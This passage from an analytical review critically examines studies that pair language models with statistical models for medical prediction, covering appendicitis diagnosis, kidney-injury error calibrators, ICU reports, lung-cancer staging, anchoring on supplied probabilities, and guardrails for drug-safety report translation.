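ClaMPAPP again missed the fewest cases of the systems in the table, apart from the rule that labels everyone positive. But its specificity, the share of children without appendicitis it correctly labelled negative, was 39%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. Its negative results were also unreliable. Of the 43 children it labelled negative, 15 (35%) had appendicitis, compared with two of 90 in Regensburg.

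Bateni and Abdolali emphasise that ClaMPAPP had the highest accuracy and F1 score in Düsseldorf. The F1 score combines sensitivity, the share of sick children labelled positive, with precision, the share of positive labels that are right:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of missed cases. True negatives don't appear in the formula, so a high score is easy to get when most patients are sick. In Düsseldorf, 230 of the 301 children had appendicitis. Labelling every child positive would give an F1 score of 460/531, or 0.866, compared with ClaMPAPP's 0.881. It would also give 76% accuracy, which is higher than any of the six language models and not far below ClaMPAPP's 81%.

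Averaging sensitivity and specificity gives sick and healthy children equal weight as groups. On this average, GPT-5.5 scored higher in Düsseldorf (76% to ClaMPAPP's 66%), but ClaMPAPP scored higher in Regensburg (87% to GPT-5.5's 75%).

A missed case is usually worse than a false positive, so equal weights may not be right either. In Düsseldorf, ClaMPAPP found 63 more cases than GPT-5.5 and produced 33 more false positives, so it is better if a missed case is at least half as bad as a false positive. Labelling everyone positive would find the other 15 cases, with 28 more false positives, and is better than ClaMPAPP if a missed case is more than about twice as bad. Most doctors would probably consider it much more than twice as bad, because a positive result from ClaMPAPP leads to further examination, not directly to surgery. On these figures, the Düsseldorf hospital would have done better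 to examine every child. In Regensburg, that would be true only if a missed case were at least 44 times as bad as a false positive.

A different threshold might make ClaMPAPP more useful in Düsseldorf. The fairest way to compare it with GPT-5.5 would be to raise ClaMPAPP's threshold until the two models had the same specificity, and then count the missed cases.

The figure of 15 missed cases in Düsseldorf is also doubtful as a result for the complete system. Bateni and Abdolali report that ClaMPAPP had 215 true positives, 28 true negatives, 43 false positives and 15 missed cases there. These are exactly the counts they report for LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, in an earlier comparison of five statistical models on the original tables. ClaMPAPP is supposed to use XGBoost, which had 211 true positives, 33 true negatives, 38 false positives and 19 missed cases in that comparison. XGBoost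 could have produced LightGBM's counts by chance when it worked from imperfect notes, but a copying mistake or a different model in the final system seems more likely.

The decline between hospitals is unsurprising, and the language model probably isn't the main cause. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier models on the same 301 children, using the tables directly, and found an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.85, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 in Regensburg. Family doctors in Düsseldorf tended to refer children once appendicitis was already fairly clear, and the records showed a visible appendix in only 24% of children, against 65% in Regensburg. Surgeons operated on 81% of the Düsseldorf children, so tissue samples settled most diagnoses and knowing the Regensburg labelling rule helped less. Adding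 80% of the Düsseldorf cases to the training data raised the AUROC only to between 0.84 and 0.87.

### Whether the stated risks are right

ClaMPAPP's expected calibration error was smaller in Düsseldorf (9.6 percentage points) than in Regensburg (16.7), although it ranked the Düsseldorf children much less well.

The two hospitals' errors had different shapes. Analysts describe them by fitting a line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a probability:

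actual log-odds = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

Perfect calibration has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In Regensburg, the intercept was −2.94 and the slope 1.11, so the stated risks were far too high. A stated risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 5%. In Düsseldorf, the intercept was −0.06 and the slope 0.51, so the stated risks were too extreme. A stated risk of 5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 17%, and a stated risk of 95% to about 81%.

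Bateni and Abdolali corrected the risks with this kind of formula, and the expected calibration error fell to 3.9 points in Regensburg and 2.6 in Düsseldorf. However, they fitted and tested each correction on the same children, which makes the corrections look better than they would on new children. The Regensburg correction would make the risks less accurate in Düsseldorf, where it would turn a stated risk of 50% into about 5% when the actual risk was about 49%.

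### What extraction costs

In Regensburg, XGBoost was less accurate when a language model filled in the fields. It was right for 89.5% of children when it used the original table and 85.1% when it used values extracted from the notes. False positives rose from 20 to 28 and missed cases from one to two. The first test had 200 children and the second 202, which the paper doesn't explain. With so few children, some of the difference in accuracy could be chance.

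The corresponding figures in Düsseldorf are 81.1% and 80.7%, but the second matches LightGBM's result on the original tables, so the small difference between them can't be used to measure how much extraction reduces performance.

In another experiment, Bateni and Abdolali swapped the two halves of each template and had Llama rewrite the text again. The facts in the tables were the same, so a perfect writer and reader would have given XGBoost the same values as before. In Regensburg, accuracy fell again, to 80.7%. XGBoost made 21 errors with the original table, 30 with the notes and 39 with the reordered notes. Almost all the additional errors were false positives, and XGBoost missed no cases of appendicitis with the reordered notes.

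Bateni and Abdolali conclude that ClaMPAPP is more robust to reordering than the language models. That was true in Regensburg, where GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 75% to 62%. In Düsseldorf, all six language models became more accurate after reordering, with GPT-5.5 reaching 79.7% and o3-pro 79.4%, while ClaMPAPP's accuracy fell to 76.4%, which is what labelling every child positive would achieve. At both hospitals, reordering led GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to label more children positive. This helped in Düsseldorf, where 76% of the children had appendicitis, and mostly hurt in Regensburg, where 43% did.

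Small error rates add up when a record has many fields. If each of 36 values has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about a third of children will have a completely correct record. Accuracy can be lower on real documents. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) compared extracted values with experts' annotations of clinical documents. Accuracy was above 95% for laboratory values but ranged from 40% to 95% for exact dates. On 14 documents from other institutions, accuracy for laboratory measurements was above 85%.

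Most of these errors won't change the diagnosis, because it depends mainly on a few fields. In the 2021 study, Marcinkevics and colleagues found that six of the 38 variables were enough to match the full model. Removing all the ultrasound findings lowered the random forest's AUROC from 0.96 to 0.85, while removing signs of peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining, lowered it only to 0.95. A hospital should therefore measure extraction accuracy separately for the ultrasound fields, because the average over all 36 fields could be high even if the language model often got the appendix diameter wrong.

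### The same division of work in student advice

Atkinson's pipeline divides the work the same way to decide which university students need help. The study tested only the decision model, with all fields taken from an existing table, so it did not measure how extraction affects the decisions.

The test used 800 students from the Open University in Britain, at 14, 28, 56 and 112 days into a course. The possible actions were a tutor call, extra material, a reminder, a lighter workload or nothing. Atkinson wrote a short rule that defined the right answer. For example, a score below 40 normally meant a tutor call, while a student who went on to pass, had a score of at least 60 and submitted work no more than three days late needed no action. The rule used the student's final result, which the models didn't receive.

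XGBoost, trained on 2,240 students labelled by this rule, matched the rule 99.8% of the time on day 14 and 89.9% on day 112. A small neural network that used each student's history matched it 99.8% and 95.4% of the time, but on a different group of students. GPT-4o with ordinary document retrieval matched it between 63% and 67% of the time. On day 56, GPT-4o did worse than always recommending no action, which would have been right for 70% of students.

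GPT-4o recommended help far too often. Given the same 12 fields as XGBoost, it recommended action for 73.5% of students on day 56, compared with 29.9% under the rule. Atkinson estimates that a university with 10,000 students would make about 4,360 unnecessary contacts in each round. The 89.8% agreement that the paper's main table gives for this version on that day can't be right, because the two rates differ by 43.6 points, which limits agreement to 56.4%. The paper gives a figure of 51.9% elsewhere, which is within that limit.

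A language model that graded the recommendations didn't detect the problem. It scored GPT-4o with database access higher than GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval (0.818 compared with 0.743), even though the database version agreed with the rule less often.

XGBoost's high agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the task was to reproduce a six-step rule from most of the inputs the rule uses. Atkinson acknowledges this and considers GPT-4o's excessive recommendations the more reliable finding. It is also unclear whether better advice would have helped the students, because nobody compared the rule with real advisers' decisions.

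The most useful result came from a version of GPT-4o that Atkinson added after seeing the others fail. Its prompt included examples, criteria for each action and a statement that most students need no help. Agreement rose to between 87.6% and 93.5%, and on day 112 it was only 2.3 points below XGBoost's. The model now recommended help slightly too rarely. The comparison is rough because the paper's tables are inconsistent for day 14. The rule recommends action for 10.3% of students in one table, but a tutor call for 93.0% in the other.

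Even so, much of the original gap seems to have come from not telling GPT-4o what counted as a right answer. GPT-5.5, o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the same disadvantage in the appendicitis study. Giving them the Regensburg labelling rule and a few dozen training cases would show how much of ClaMPAPP's lead over them comes from using a separate statistical model.

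## Kidney injury and intensive care: predicting when the language model is wrong

In the kidney study by Dasula and colleagues, a language model and a statistical model answer the same question, and the researchers use the statistical model to estimate whether the language model's answer is right. The appendicitis system can't show how well a statistical model detects a wrong diagnosis, because its language model doesn't make one.

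Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors recognise mainly from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Dasula and colleagues drew 10,000 admissions, half of them with kidney injury, from about 209,000 in MIMIC-IV, a research database of American hospital records. They trained XGBoost on 8,000 of these, and it did as well with the 50 most influential features as with all 321. The language model was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that a hospital can run on its own computers to keep records private. Both models assessed the same 300 of the remaining 2,000 admissions.

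Qwen received each patient's features as text. It had to answer yes or no, state its confidence from 0 to 1, and list the five features that mattered most. Some prompts also contained four solved examples, XGBoost's five most important features for that patient according to SHAP values, or both. The counts in the table were calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores.

| System | Accuracy | Injuries found (of 153) | False positives (of 147) | Average stated confidence |
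|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, patient data only | 49.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.856 |
| Qwen, with XGBoost's top features | 52.0% | 11 | 2 | 0.856 |
| Qwen, with solved examples | 68.3% | 70 | 12 | 0.937 |
| Qwen, with both | 75.3% | 96 | 17 | 0.939 |
| XGBoost | 82.3% | 103 | 3 | – |

Qwen answered "no injury" for every patient when given only the patient data, so its 49% accuracy was the share of patients who had no injury. Adding the solved examples made it usable, and Dasula and colleagues built their error predictor for that version, which made 95 mistakes, 83 of them missed injuries.

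### Stated confidence

Qwen's confidence was almost useless for finding those mistakes. It averaged 0.937 with the solved examples and stayed between 0.934 and 0.943 across patient groups in which Qwen's accuracy ranged from 54% to 74%. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.533. Qwen's expected calibration error was 0.254, the gap between its average confidence of 93.7% and its accuracy of 68.3%. When Qwen also received XGBoost's top features, its accuracy rose by seven percentage points, but its confidence rose by only 0.002.

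Dasula and colleagues conclude that the model's stated confidence doesn't help predict whether its answer is correct. That is nearly true for this model and these prompts, but they tested only one small model and made it fill in a rigid answer form.

Larger comparisons also give little evidence that a language model has special knowledge of its own mistakes. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked models to judge whether they would answer questions correctly. The average judgement of all the models predicted each model's correctness better than its own judgement did, except in one case where the two were nearly equal. On three of six benchmarks, a simple outside classifier matched or beat the model's own confidence.

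Another approach, used in *LLM Microscope* (2025), predicts whether a language model's answer is correct from the model's internal activity as it produces the first token of that answer. The predictions were about 75% accurate, but they require access to the model's internals, which a hospital doesn't have if it rents a model over the internet. Dasula and colleagues needed only Qwen's output and the XGBoost model.

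### The attribution disagreement score

Their idea was that Qwen might be less reliable when it listed different reasons from XGBoost. To measure the difference, they compared Qwen's five features with the five that had the largest SHAP values, using Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how similarly two lists rank the same items:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

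attribution disagreement score = 1 − τ

The score is 0 for identical rankings and 2 for exactly reversed ones. If a feature appears on only one list, it takes the next rank after the end of the other list. An invented example with lists of three shows how this works.

| Feature | XGBoost's rank | Language model's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1 | 2 |
| Age | 2 | 1 |
| Potassium | 3 | 4 (not listed) |
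| Heart rate | 4 (not listed) | 3 |

Four features make six pairs. The two rankings order creatinine and age differently, and also potassium and heart rate, but agree on the other four pairs. So τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, and the disagreement score is 0.67.

Oddly, two lists of five features with none in common score lower (about 1.71, with the usual correction for ties) than two lists of the same five features in reverse order (2). With patient data alone, Qwen's average of 1.54 was close to the score for a list that shared no features with XGBoost's. Adding solved examples raised accuracy by 19 points but lowered the average score only to 1.40.

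Qwen's list also contains only the features it named when asked for reasons, and these may not be the ones that affected its answer. Lenders face the same problem when a language model explains a credit decision. And the score leaves out the answers, so two models could list identical features and still give different answers about the patient.

### The calibrator

Dasula and colleagues then trained a second statistical model, which they call a calibrator, to estimate the probability that Qwen was right about a patient. It had seven inputs:

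- the attribution disagreement score
- the share of features common to both lists
- whether both lists had the same feature first
- how often the models agreed on whether a shared feature raised or lowered the risk
- XGBoost's confidence
- Qwen's confidence
- the difference between the two confidences

The training labels recorded whether Qwen's answer was right. The researchers used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the patients and tests it on the rest. They tried logistic regression and a new XGBoost model, whose scores they converted to probabilities by fitting a logistic curve (Platt scaling).

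| Estimate of Qwen's reliability | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's stated confidence | 0.533 | 0.254 |
| Logistic regression | 0.551 | 0.043 |
| XGBoost with Platt scaling | 0.710 | 0.080 |

Logistic regression had the smaller calibration error but was barely better than guessing at finding Qwen's mistakes. A calibrator can produce both results by estimating the same chance that Qwen is right for nearly every patient, here about 68%, which was Qwen's overall accuracy.

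Qwen's results at different levels of XGBoost confidence suggest why the simpler model failed.

| XGBoost's confidence | Patients | XGBoost right | Qwen right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 35 | 26 (74%) | 19 (54%) |
| 70–85% | 160 | 117 (73%) | 118 (74%) |
| 85–100% | 105 | 104 (99%) | 68 (65%) |

As XGBoost's confidence increases, Qwen's accuracy rises from 54% to 74% and then falls to 65%. Logistic regression gives that confidence a single weight, so its estimate of Qwen's reliability must either always rise or always fall as confidence increases. Boosted trees can treat the middle range separately.

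Dasula and colleagues describe an "inverse difficulty effect", in which Qwen does worst on the patients who are easiest for XGBoost. Their figures only partly support this. Qwen was surprisingly inaccurate in the bottom row, where XGBoost was most confident, but it was even less accurate in the top row, where XGBoost was least confident. The top row has only 35 patients, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

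For 77% of patients, the XGBoost calibrator correctly predicted whether Qwen would be right. Always predicting "right" would have scored 68%, so the calibrator was correct for only about 26 more patients out of 300. It also had only 95 mistakes to learn from, all made by one language model on one task, and nobody has tested it at another hospital.

### What a plain disagreement flag would do

The calibrator's inputs leave out the simplest signal, whether the two models gave the same answer. Dasula and colleagues didn't test flagging cases where the models disagreed, but they published enough information to work out how well this would have performed.

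| | XGBoost right | XGBoost wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen right | 196 (65.3%) | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen wrong | 51 (17.0%) | 44 (14.7%) |

On a yes-or-no question, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The flag would therefore mark 51 + 9 = 60 patients, or 20%. Qwen was wrong about 51 of them, a flag precision of 85%. But the catch rate is only 54%, or 51 of Qwen's 95 mistakes. The false-alarm rate is low, at 4%, or 9 of its 205 correct answers. Of the 240 answers on which the models agreed, 44 were wrong, a residual error of 18%.

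The catch rate was low because the two models often made mistakes on the same patients. Qwen was wrong about 31.7% of patients and XGBoost about 17.7%, and both were wrong about 44 patients. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about only 17 patients (5.6%), and the flag would have caught 82% of Qwen's mistakes. The models had the same information about each patient, and some kidney injuries may not have been detectable from it.

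Nearly all the shared mistakes were missed injuries, because XGBoost had only three false positives. The totals imply that both models answered "injury" for 64 patients, and at most three of those answers were wrong. Both answered "no injury" for 176 patients, but between 41 and 44 of them (about one in four) had kidney injury. A doctor could therefore have trusted the models' agreement only when they predicted an injury.

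Half the patients in the sample had kidney injury, so the second figure is worse than it would be on an ordinary ward. If 10% had it and the models made each kind of mistake at the same rate, about 3% of the patients whom both models cleared would have an injury. More than a quarter of all injuries would still be missed by both models and not flagged.

The flag worked well only when XGBoost's confidence was high. Among the 105 patients for whom it was above 85%, Qwen made 37 mistakes and XGBoost made one, so the flag would have caught at least 36 of Qwen's mistakes. Among the other 195 patients, the flag would have caught 14 or 15 of Qwen's 58 mistakes. A hospital could flag all 195 of these patients as well as every disagreement, but that would send more than three-quarters of the 300 patients to a doctor.

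Even so, the plain flag would have done slightly better than the calibrator. Treating agreement as a prediction that Qwen is right would have been correct for 82% of patients, compared with the calibrator's 77%, with an AUROC of about 0.75 compared with 0.71. The sample is too small to establish that the flag is better, but the flag needs no training and no list of reasons. The calibrator still has the advantage of giving each patient a probability, and adding disagreement as an eighth input might improve it considerably.

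### Whether XGBoost should simply decide

The flag's 82% accuracy is the same as XGBoost's accuracy at predicting kidney injury because the flag is based on whether Qwen agrees with XGBoost. On a yes-or-no question, agreement shows that Qwen is right, and disagreement that it is wrong, only when XGBoost itself is right. The flag therefore can't be more accurate about Qwen than XGBoost is about the patient.

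It seems odd to use XGBoost only as a check if it is that much better than Qwen. XGBoost was right in 51 of the 60 disagreements. A doctor who reviewed all 60 without error would have got nine more right than following XGBoost, raising accuracy from 82.3% to 85.3%. Dasula and colleagues also tried using XGBoost's confidence to choose between the models, but this was no better than using XGBoost alone.

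So XGBoost should make the prediction for this task. Dasula and colleagues don't argue otherwise. They say that hospitals increasingly use language models alongside statistical ones, often without testing them properly, and that someone needs to know when the language model's answers are unreliable. That is a fair reason to study the problem, but it applies best to a language model with a broader job, such as summarising a patient's condition, where XGBoost can check the statement about kidney risk, one of many in the summary.

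A language model's prediction would also be worth considering if the model had information that the statistical model lacked, such as a nurse's description of how the patient looked. Qwen received only features from the same records, so it had no extra information.

Other recent work on hospital prediction also relies on a trained model for the risk estimate. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a trained model with prompted language models for predicting deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. Changing the prompt changed the language models' classifications and the features they emphasised, so the paper advises caution about treating the numbers they produce as risks. *A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) uses boosted trees to predict which patients with diabetes will return to hospital.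 It uses a language model only to extract information from text, much as the appendicitis system does.

### Giving the language model XGBoost's reasons

A hospital can put the statistical model's output in the language model's prompt instead of comparing the two models' answers afterwards. Dasula and colleagues tested a version of this by giving Qwen the five most important features from XGBoost, with the size and direction of each feature's effect.

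Without solved examples, Qwen repeated the other model's features but hardly changed its answers. The two lists now had about four of five features in common, and Qwen gave the same direction of effect for 99.9% of the shared features. The disagreement score fell from 1.54 to 0.88. But Qwen predicted kidney injury for only 13 of the 300 patients, and its accuracy rose by just three points. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption". The disagreement score is therefore a poor measure of reasoning once the prompt contains the other model's list, because Qwen can lower the score by copying that list.

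With the solved examples, the added features helped more. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, and Qwen found 26 more injuries with five more false positives. The features may have helped partly by revealing XGBoost's answer, since XGBoost probably predicted an injury if all five raise the risk. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge this leak but doubt that Qwen simply copied XGBoost, because Qwen remained less accurate. The false positives support their view, since Qwen had 17 and XGBoost had three, which means Qwen must have contradicted XGBoost about at least 14 patients without a kidney injury.

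A general list of important features avoids the leak because it is the same for every patient. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *XAI4LLM*, using ChatGPT and 920 heart disease records. They trained conventional models, sorted the features into high, medium and low importance, and put the ranking in the prompt. The conventional models generally remained more accurate than ChatGPT, but the gap narrowed a good deal when the prompt also included solved examples. In both studies, listing the important features seems to have worked best when the language model also had cases showing how to use them.

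### Reports for intensive care

A risk estimate might also improve a language model's advice. *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk* (Yeh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an XGBoost model that predicts death in intensive care. The XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.829 on later admissions from the same database, MIMIC-IV. GPT-4o turned each patient's data into a report that interpreted the risk factors and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up.

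The researchers chose 120 admissions and gave GPT-4o either the patient data alone, the data with the predicted risk of death, or the data with both that risk and the SHAP values. They tried three kinds of prompt with each of these inputs, which produced 1,080 reports. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored every report on 25 items worth up to four points each, for a maximum of 100.

| Prompt | Patient data | Data and risk | Data, risk and SHAP values |
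|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed instructions | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Five-turn conversation | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

The risk and SHAP values together raised the score significantly with every prompt, but by only 1.2 to 5.3 points. The risk alone made a significant difference only in the five-turn conversation, where it added one point. Better prompting had a far larger effect, as moving from the simple prompt to the conversation added about 20 points without XGBoost's output.

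Claude's scores also need some caution. Six clinicians, working in panels of three, had rated 90 earlier reports, and Claude's scores agreed with theirs almost perfectly, at 0.979 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But those 90 reports came from the same three kinds of prompt, which produced reports of very different quality. A rater who can tell a poor report from an excellent one will get a high agreement figure on such a set, so the figure doesn't establish that Claude can detect a difference of one point. Yeh and colleagues add that language models may agree with each other because of similar training.

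A bigger limitation is that the scores measure the report's quality, not whether its advice was right or helped anyone. A report that discusses a 40% risk of death and its causes may look more thorough even if the 40% figure is wrong. Yeh and colleagues present the work as a feasibility study and call for tests of how such reports affect doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes.

*Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025) had even less human review. It passes a heart failure risk score to four language-model agents that explain the score and suggest what to do. The only clinician who assessed their output had helped develop the method.

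### Lymph nodes in lung cancer

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Integrate Clinical Knowledge and Machine Learning Predictions*, measured accuracy directly. They wanted to predict before surgery whether lung cancer had spread to lymph nodes in the middle of the chest, which affects whether a patient should have drug treatment first. They used the records of 767 patients who had surgery at Peking University Cancer Hospital. Laboratory examination of the removed tissue had found this spread in 104 of them (13.6%).

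The researchers trained logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a small neural network. For each patient, they gave a language model the clinical data, the text of the scan report and one statistical model's probability. They instructed it to estimate the risk from the clinical data first, then revise that estimate using the probability. They ran each prompt five times and combined the answers by taking the mean, median, highest or lowest. *The Power of Combining Data and Knowledge* (2024) used GPT-4o in an earlier version of the method.

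| System | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano alone (mean of five answers) | 0.749 |
| Random forest alone | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4 alone (mean of five answers) | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression alone | 0.759 |
| All four statistical models combined | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 nano given the logistic regression's probability | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.4 nano given the random forest's probability | 0.781 |

Across three language models, four statistical models and four ways of combining their answers, the combination had a higher AUROC than the statistical model alone in 47 of 48 comparisons. That is encouraging, but all 48 used the same patients, so they are far from independent. Only 14 were significant at the 5% level, and Yu and colleagues advise caution about those because they ran so many tests. They also chose the best combinations after seeing the results. The abstract reports an AUROC of 0.781 and an average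 precision of 0.420, but these come from different combinations.

The best system's AUROC was 0.014 higher than that of the four combined statistical models, but AUROC typically varied by 0.05 or more between the ten groups of patients in the cross-validation. Even if the gain is real, the language model's medical knowledge may not have caused it. The language model had the full scan report, while the statistical models had only a few features extracted from it. Combining any two reasonably good predictions that make different mistakes also tends to improve accuracy. Yu and colleagues could have tested this by averaging the language model's separate estimate with the random forest's probability. If the average did just as well, the probability would not need to be in the prompt, and the two estimates could still be checked for disagreement.

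A clinician also reviewed the language model's reasoning for 100 patients, giving it the top mark in 91 cases and the next highest in the other nine. Those marks can't have separated good predictions from bad ones very well, because an AUROC of 0.78 means that many predictions were poor. A doctor who judged the predictions by their explanations would probably have trusted the wrong ones nearly as much as the right ones.

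### The risk of copying

If a language model just repeats the estimate in its prompt, it adds no information, and its agreement may falsely reassure a doctor. Good average accuracy doesn't rule this out. In the credit card study by Datta and Prahallad, adding the random forest's probability to the prompt raised the language model's AUROC almost to the forest's own, which would also happen if the model were copying that probability.

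Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, measured how often GPT-3.5 changed answers supplied by RoBERTa, a smaller model trained for each task. GPT-3.5 also received RoBERTa's confidence in each answer. It changed about 0.2% of the answers on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive. On a third task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, it changed 12.5% of the answers, and 65% of those changes were right. It mostly changed answers when RoBERTa's confidence was low.

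In the same study, giving GPT-3.5 mostly wrong answers from RoBERTa lowered its accuracy. On a set of questions that people had written to fool models like RoBERTa, RoBERTa was right 31% of the time and GPT-3.5 alone was right 55% of the time. With RoBERTa's answers in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 47%.

GPT-3.5 is old, but newer models also follow supplied numbers closely. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four versions of language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, medical cases in which they could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then worked out which costs would best explain each model's choices. If p is the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

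- diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × cost of a false positive
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed case
- deferring: a fixed cost

The choice with the lowest expected penalty depends only on p. If the penalty is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a missed case and 0.4 for deferral, it is best to rule out the disease when p is below 10%, diagnose it when p is above 60% and defer in between.

When the prompt contained no probability, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting made the choice that such a rule predicts from the model's separately stated probability in 74.6% of cases. When the prompt included a reference probability calculated from the data, GPT-5's choices matched the rule in 99.2% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's match rate rose from 73.1% to 98.8%. The supplied number almost determined these models' choices, although they also had the rest of the patient's information. GPT-5 matched the rule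 in 100% of cases when the researchers gave it its own earlier estimate, so the number didn't have to come from a better source to have this effect.

The models also deferred less often when they were given a probability. In the invented example, this is like raising the penalty for deferring from 0.4 to 0.6, which narrows the range of probabilities that lead to deferral from 10–60% to 15–40%. Fewer deferrals are welcome if the probability is right, but if it is wrong, the language model is less likely to send the patient to a doctor who might notice the error.

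*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews experiments in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulled a language model's estimates toward it, as happens with people. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), language models also moved toward whatever a clinician had suggested, and misleading suggestions made their results worse than if they had worked alone. More reasoning before the answer reduced the damage. Instructions in the prompt helped some models, but they didn't reliably stop the most resistant one from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

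None of the three medical studies that put a statistical model's output in the prompt tested what happens when that output is deliberately wrong. Researchers could easily test this by replacing a patient's 10% risk with 60%, leaving everything else unchanged, and counting how often the language model's answer changes to match.

A hospital that wants to give the language model the statistical model's probability can still get an independent second opinion by running the language model twice, first without the probability and then with it. Yu and colleagues' prompt asks for two estimates in this order, but the probability is already in the text when the language model writes the first estimate. Two separate runs avoid that problem and cost about twice as much.

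## Drug-safety reports: one strict check and two uncertainty scores

A second model can check a prediction of kidney injury by answering the same yes-or-no question, but a translated medical report contains dozens of facts, so no single prediction can confirm all of it. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes three narrower checks for such reports. The team, from Harvard and the drug company GSK, released a preprint in 2024 and published the paper in *Scientific Reports* in July 2025.

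Clinical trials can't reveal every side effect of a medicine, so drug companies keep collecting reports after it goes on sale, a task known as pharmacovigilance. The reports describe adverse events, medical problems that follow treatment, whether or not the drug caused them. GSK's database holds more than four million reports from over two decades. They arrive in many languages, and an outside contractor had been translating them into English. The new system takes a Japanese report, which combines free text with coded fields, and writes an English account for GSK's safety staff.

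The researchers adapted three small open models using 40,000 general translation pairs and 131,037 past reports in Japanese, Spanish, French and German, each paired with the contractor's English version. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices a model has for each token. They chose the multilingual model mt5-xl because it reached 1.43, while the other two stayed above 100.

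### Why an invented drug name must never get through

NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* defines a never event as a safety incident that strong national safeguards should make "wholly preventable". Hakim and colleagues apply the term to a translation that names a drug the original report doesn't mention.

Suppose a Japanese report says that a patient had liver failure after taking drug A, but the English version names drug B. The case is then counted against drug B instead of drug A, and investigators may spend time on the wrong drug. If the reaction is rare, a few reports may be all the evidence there is, so losing one could delay a warning.

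A human reviewer might correct the name, but Hakim and colleagues argue that correction could come too late for some errors, because people may later remember the false statement as true. They therefore want software to remove such errors before anyone reads the text.

But calling something a never event doesn't create a safeguard against it. NHS England's *Evolving our approach to patient safety* acknowledges that many incidents on its list lack barriers strong enough to make them wholly preventable. In NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework*, 48% of respondents wanted a different process that didn't require every incident to have such barriers. The term is justified for GSK's system only if the check on drug names almost never fails.

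### How often the translations were wrong

The researchers selected 210 Japanese reports covering vaccines, general medicines and specialised products such as cancer drugs, giving priority to serious cases. Bilingual experts first checked the contractor's translations and established a reference version of each. Two other safety experts then independently compared the language model's output with that reference, and a senior expert settled disagreements. A report counted as having a given type of error if that error occurred at least once.

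| Problem in the language model's output | Reports (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing adverse event, or wrong outcome | 149 (71%) |
| Wrong dates or times | 135 (64%) |
| Nonsensical phrases | 135 (64%) |
| Wrong drug name or drug information | 127 (60%) |
| Contradictions | 86 (41%) |
| Wrong dosage | 34 (16%) |

The experts judged 73 of the 210 reports (35%) clinically accurate. The preprint's main text gives error rates of 66% for adverse events, 60% for dates and 59% for drug names, slightly lower than those in its table. The text also lists 45% of the outputs as perfectly clear, compared with 15% in the table.

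A larger, newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but some of the mistakes may have come from the training data. When the bilingual experts checked the contractor's translations of the same 210 reports, they judged that only 125 captured the original meaning well enough, and they found added information in 169. A language model trained on such pairs may learn to add information too.

### Distance from past reports

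The first check runs before translation and looks for documents that don't belong, such as a news article sent to the wrong address. The language model's encoder, the part that processes the source text, turns each token into a list of numbers. The program averages these lists to get one embedding for the whole document:

document embedding e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the lists for the document's n tokens. The program then measures the straight-line distance from e to the nearest embeddings of past reports. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can reject the document or send it to a person. This method needs no labelled examples, which is useful because nobody can list everything that might arrive by mistake.

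Hakim and colleagues tested it on a sample of 80 reports and 25 documents that didn't belong. Fourteen of the 25 were Japanese Wikipedia articles, seven were made-up case reports in the usual format, two were unrelated Japanese texts and two were in other languages. The preprint reports an AUROC of 0.80 but no catch rate or false-alarm rate at any threshold.

The preprint also describes the out-of-place documents as separable from genuine reports, with three exceptions. If this means that 22 of the 25 had larger distances than every genuine report, the AUROC should have been at least 0.88. Either that interpretation or one of the figures is wrong.

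An AUROC of 0.80 is disappointing when more than half of the out-of-place documents are encyclopedia articles. GSK's real intake probably contains harder cases, such as a complaint about damaged packaging or a doctor's question about a dose. The seven made-up reports are more like these cases, but the preprint gives no separate result for them.

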